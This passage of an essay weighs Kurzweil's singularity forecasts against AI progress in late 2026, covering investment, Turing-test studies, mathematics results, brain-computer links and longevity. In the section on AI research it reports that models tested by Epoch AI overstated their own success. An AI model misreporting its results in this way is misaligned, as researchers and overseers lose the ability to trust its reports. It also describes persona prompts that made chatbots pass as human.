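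One good year is weak evidence for this, because productivity figures fluctuate and statisticians often revise them. The J-curve has the same weakness as Gartner's trough. Its supporters can interpret any poor result as the dip before the rise unless they say in advance how long the dip should last.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. The Richmond Fed quotes his view that it is hard to get very large gains from the kinds of task current AI can do. In 2024 he estimated that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the work in the economy over ten years and save about 14% of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the decade. The method is sound for a fixed list of tasks, but the result depends on what AI could do when he wrote. If machines learn to do half of all work at the same saving, the gain would be more than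 ten times as large.

### A bubble, slow adoption or a correction?

The historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), compares the AI boom with two earlier ones that ended badly, the American railways before the crash of 1873 and the fibre-optic networks of 1995 to 2000. Both technologies were useful, but many of their investors lost their money. The comparison suggests that AI investors could be ruined too, even if AI changes the world.

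In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that progress in AI methods, product development and adoption each move at their own speed. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need changes on a similar scale, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis prediction program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

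A common reply is that ChatGPT spread far faster than electricity because people already had computers and phones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people have tried such tools but use them for only a small part of their working time, and the surveys of executives support this. A better reply is that a sufficiently capable agent could use a company's existing software and procedures, much as a new employee does, so the company would have little to rearrange. Whether adoption takes years or decades depends largely on how close AI agents come to this. The share of agent projects that companies cancel by the end of 2027 will be some evidence of how close they are.

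On Kurzweil's account of hype, the fall in shares is a financial correction that will hardly affect the technology. He made the same point about the internet, whose use grew steadily through the crash of 2000. The three readings lead to different expectations for 2027 and 2028:

| Reading | Investment | Use and productivity | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bubble in a useful technology | Deep cuts, write-downs and failures among indebted builders | Use keeps growing, but revenue falls far short of costs | Progress slows as companies buy fewer chips |
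| Slow adoption | Could rise or fall | Use deepens gradually, with small gains in productivity | Systems keep improving without much effect on output |
| A financial correction | Shares stay low for a while, but large companies keep building | Revenue keeps growing quickly | Progress continues at the pace of 2024 to 2026 |

Slow adoption could itself burst the bubble. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but the companies building data centres need revenue by 2030. A collapse in investment would therefore not refute that forecast or show that AI had stopped improving.

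Furman's model suggests that the economy as a whole could bear a bust. If the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in 2027 and a quarter of a point lower in 2028, without a recession. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. That is a serious limitation because the new forms of borrowing that Van Nieuwerburgh describes are where a bust would do the most damage. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described three possible outcomes for AI: smooth adoption, rapid adoption with widespread job losses, and economic hardship from investments that never pay off.

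AI's dependence on rising spending also weakens Kurzweil's comparison with the internet. People could keep going online after 2000 because telecom companies had already laid more cable than anyone needed. AI developers have relied on buying many more chips every year. The total computing power of the chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would still raise it by about 49% a year. If spending halved in 2027, the computing power sold that year would be about a quarter lower than in 2026, although the total in use would continue to grow.

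## AI in late 2026 against the forecasts for 2029 and 2045

In late 2026, AI systems solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades and pass for human in short conversations, but they still make mistakes that few people would make. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 therefore looks plausible, but the Singularity by 2045 looks much less so because it also depends on nanotechnology, links between brains and computers, and longer lives, all of which have advanced far less than AI software.

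### What Kurzweil predicts now

Kurzweil has kept both dates but changed what he expects to happen by then:

| Source | By 2029 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | A computer passes the Turing test | No forecast |
| 2005 book | The same | One year's new machines have a billion times the power of all human brains |
| 2024 book | The same, under strict rules | People extend their minds millions-fold through links to remote computers |
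| Recent interview | AGI, with expertise in thousands of fields | People merge with AI and become a thousand times more intelligent |

The last row comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, which summarizes the interview. In it, Kurzweil argues that a machine that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person, whereas AGI must be an expert in thousands of fields and combine insights from them. No human has expertise that broad, so this forecast is harder to meet than the one from 1999.

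In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expected that any machine able to pass a proper Turing test would already be far better than the best people in most fields. It would have to hide this ability, because the judges would know it was a machine if, for example, it solved every mathematical problem instantly.

Other forecasters have moved their dates closer, but Kurzweil has not. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but he saw no reason to change that prediction or his date of 2045 for the singularity. In another interview, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that 2026 would bring things that "remind us of AGI" without convincing people, and that 2027 or 2028 might convince them.

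His descriptions of the merger vary more. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he describes AI as a way for people to expand who they are, because they made it by putting language and purpose into a machine. On that reading, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge with AI, so the forecast can hardly turn out wrong. In the 2024 book, he predicts more specifically that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to remote computers, which will give them thousands of times more capacity than their biological brains.

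### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has one test with rules that he agreed in advance with an opponent. His $20,000 bet on the Turing test, which he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, runs until the end of 2029. According to *Bet 1* (2002), the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, if Kapor wins. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

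1. A committee with one member for each side and one from the middle ground chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge decides which candidates are human. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

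A full session has at least three such rounds. All candidates may invent their life stories, but the human candidates may not use a computer to help them think.

A computer that imitates people perfectly could still fail the test. Suppose the judges cannot tell it from the people, so each ranks the four at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer then fools at least two judges 84% of the time, but it passes both parts of the test only 56% of the time. The rules do not specify how many of the three rounds it has to pass. On these assumptions it would pass at least one round 92% of the time and all three only 18% of the time, so the committee's choice of how many rounds to require could decide the bet.

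Another rule favours Kurzweil by letting him pay for a session before the final one in 2029. A single pass before the deadline wins him the bet.

The bet was still open in late 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posted a question about it, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Their median date for a machine to pass a similar long test with well-informed judges was May 2029, shortly before the bet's deadline.

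Kurzweil has not used an easy version of the Turing test to claim that his forecast came true. In 2014 contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil posted a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

### Chatbots that pass for people

Much better evidence came from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego first reported in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had to pick the person after five minutes. The participants, 126 students and 158 people who take part in online studies for pay, played 1,023 games, typically with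 eight messages each.

The best systems had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The two researchers later ran a 15-minute version with 205 online participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
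|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with the persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people did. The longer test did not restore the interrogators' advantage, but it may have helped them a little. Among online participants alone, Llama scored 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the fifteen-minute test, a difference that could be due to chance.

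Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that he mentioned five minutes, which is often taken as his standard, only in a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), a Finnish study, set no time limit, and its games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, which is closer to the length of the bet. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle with everyday Finnish, which differs a lot from the written language. But 17 of 36 judges identified the person, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Judges who relied on slang were wrong more often than right, because the model had learned to write casually. Those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better.

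The length of these games is misleading, since each judge asked only about five questions. The study also had too few judges to rule out that people in general would be right about two-thirds of the time.

None of these experiments settles the bet, because under its rules Kapor's side helps choose the judges and each judge has two hours with every candidate. A shy teenager's short replies give an interrogator little to work with in five minutes, but in two hours a judge can ask for long answers, teach the candidate a new game, or return to something it said an hour earlier. In Jones and Bergen's short games, 61% of the conversations included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future research.

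Kapor argued mainly that a machine cannot learn from text what people learn by having a body and living a life. The evidence is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective at telling the model from a person, probably because so many people have written about love or the wind on their faces. Segersven and Henttonen, however, mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

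The bet covers only text. Machines were much easier to detect in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged each system human at most 38% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English.

### From famous theorems to easy questions

Mathematics is a more direct measure of what AI can do than imitating a person, since a machine can fail at imitation by being too clever. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unpublished model on more than 370 open problems. Later that month OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in the field.

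In November AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's models also proved that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers with n rows grows as n^2.25. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Ignoring constant factors, tables with 10,000 rows need about a billion steps, compared with a trillion by the school method. In the same month, according to Scott Aaronson's blog, a start-up's system took until the third day of a run to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he had helped to formulate.

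In mathematics, AI has gone well past the level of an ordinary person, and on some problems it has done what the best specialists could not. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can check whether a proof is valid, so a machine can try many approaches and discard the failures without human help.

In October Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians questioned simulated patients and ordered tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These differences are large, but simulated patients answer questions more reliably than frightened real ones, and specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the hard cases.

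AI systems still fail at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people, each based on one that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of a question. Mistakes about what a picture showed accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

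The two results are less contradictory than they look. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. This error rate is a serious weakness in work with many steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time and never detects its mistakes will complete a twenty-step job correctly only 54% of the time.

This uneven pattern is roughly what Kurzweil predicted in 2024, when he wrote that machines would far exceed people in most fields before they passed his test. How close AI is to human level depends on whether one judges it by its best abilities or its worst. Kurzweil's newer definition of AGI gives the most weight to expertise, and the remaining question is whether AI does as well in thousands of fields as it does in mathematics. The rules of the bet are stricter, because the judges could fail a machine for one persistent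 weakness.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but Good's intelligence explosion also requires machines to come up with the research ideas. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

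Both models' reports also overstated their success. This matters for self-improvement, because a research programme that relies on its own exaggerated results will build on methods that do not work. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell whether they would have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in July. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

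A more recent result in computer science is more favourable to AI. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had checked, simplified and explained them. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than the two models that Epoch AI tested without prior knowledge of the method.

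The difference may come from the type of problem as much as from the model. Khanna and his colleagues could check the method by reasoning. Someone who invents a training method has to judge which of many ideas are worth testing, then run expensive experiments with noisy results. If that is the main obstacle, AI will speed up the theoretical part of its own development sooner than the experimental part, and the need for computing power will still limit the overall pace.

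Kurzweil's 2029 forecast does not require AI that can improve itself. He expects self-improving AI to combine with nanotechnology in the 2030s on the way to the Singularity, which leaves some years for today's AI to improve at research.

### Brains, tiny robots and longer lives

Progress in the physical parts of Kurzweil's forecast has been much slower than in AI. His plan to copy the brain's design relied on brain data doubling about once a year. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire group published one for an adult fruit fly, which has almost 140,000 neurons.

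That is one doubling every 4.3 years. Kurzweil puts the human brain at 100 billion neurons, so reaching it would take about nineteen more doublings, or until about 2108. A trend based on two animals is very crude, and better microscopes and AI may speed up the work. But even if the number of mapped neurons doubled every year from 2024 on, a map of the whole human brain would not be complete until around 2044.

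Human-level AI no longer depends on such a map, but the merger needs a link that can exchange large amounts of information with a living brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first put its device in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer by thought. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. To reach one in a thousand of them by 2045, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes every year and a half. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s.

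Kurzweil, who advises a company that develops links between brains and computers, expected in 2024 that within a decade simple versions would affect daily life as much as smartphones do. That would require healthy people to want the links, and they may not if getting one requires brain surgery. He hopes nanorobots will make surgery unnecessary by travelling to the brain through the blood.

Kurzweil had expected robots the size of blood cells by 2030. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a programmable robot about 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres, one of the smallest so far. The brain's capillaries are about a hundredth of a millimetre wide or less, so this robot is at least twenty times too big to fit through them. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the economist's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he wrote that nanotechnology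 had so far produced a lot of hype but little real progress. That is still a fair description of the work on robots inside the body.

The merger also raises the question of whether a person would survive it, which better engineering cannot answer. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that after too many changes to a brain, the person who remains may be someone else. Kurzweil thinks that expanding how they think is what makes people human.

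Kurzweil's forecast for longer life is the easiest of these to put a date on. He predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Today it adds a few months per year. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) quotes his 2024 book, in which he expects the most careful and best-informed people to reach this point around 2030. In interviews in 2026 he put it at 2032, so the predicted date is still six years away, as it was in 2024.

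Others who hope for much longer lives give later dates. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey expects an even chance by the middle or late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing, considers such gains implausible this century. Nobody could confirm the forecast in 2032, because a person's remaining life expectancy is itself a prediction. Death rates among old people would have to fall steeply for many years before anyone could be sure.

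Kurzweil expects medical progress to speed up because computer simulations will provide in hours the evidence that clinical trials take years to collect. AI already helps to design drugs. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a new trial had taken rentosertib, a lung drug it had created with generative AI. The trial will involve 320 patients over 52 weeks, and a better model cannot shorten that period. Until regulators trust simulations enough to replace such trials, AI can find new drugs much faster than doctors can test them.

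### "On the eve of the singularity"

Several technology leaders think the Singularity has already begun. Kahn lists Elon Musk, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that it started on 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. Sam Altman agreed in July that it was under way, but on a podcast released on 6 December he put the world "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He thought future models might design nanobots and a space elevator and end the common cold.

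Stripe reports that the number of companies founded through its service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50%, and the typical new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. A Nasdaq institute found 20% more one-person firms than in 2025, but hardly any growth in the number of larger new firms. This suggests that AI agents let people start businesses alone. It is good evidence of rapid change, but the change is far smaller than the rupture in human history that Kurzweil describes.

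Sceptics can accept all these figures. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a sudden takeoff because they expect limits on computing power and energy, along with real-world complexity, to slow it down. Quiggin joked in October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away, which is already out of date in mathematics. He had argued earlier that people whose lives centre on computers see extraordinary progress while cars, houses and commutes change slowly, and that argument has held up better.

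Altman expects AI to make things so cheap that GDP may fall while people live much better. This is Quiggin's case of an elasticity below one, in which computing becomes a smaller part of the economy. If Altman is right, weak growth figures would not refute the claim of a singularity, but believers would need other evidence that people's lives had improved.

### Developers who want to slow down

Altman also told the podcast's hosts that he was not very confident that fully self-improving AI would go well for people, and that governments would have to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed that laboratories agree on a series of such limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards.

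The proposal needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since smaller-scale research continues.

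Kurzweil's equations have no term for deliberate slowdowns. He assumes that anyone who can build a better machine will. Short delays like Anthropic's would hardly affect his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. Strict limits on how far AI may exceed people would probably not change the 2029 forecast either, since human-level machines would still be allowed.

Such limits would matter far more for 2045. If developers kept AI within a fixed distance of unaided human ability, machines would never become a billion times more powerful than all human brains, however cheap computing became. The 2024 version of the forecast might survive, because people who linked their brains to computers would raise the level from which the limit is measured. Altman made a similar point in December when he suggested that the limit need not last forever because "people will get smarter".
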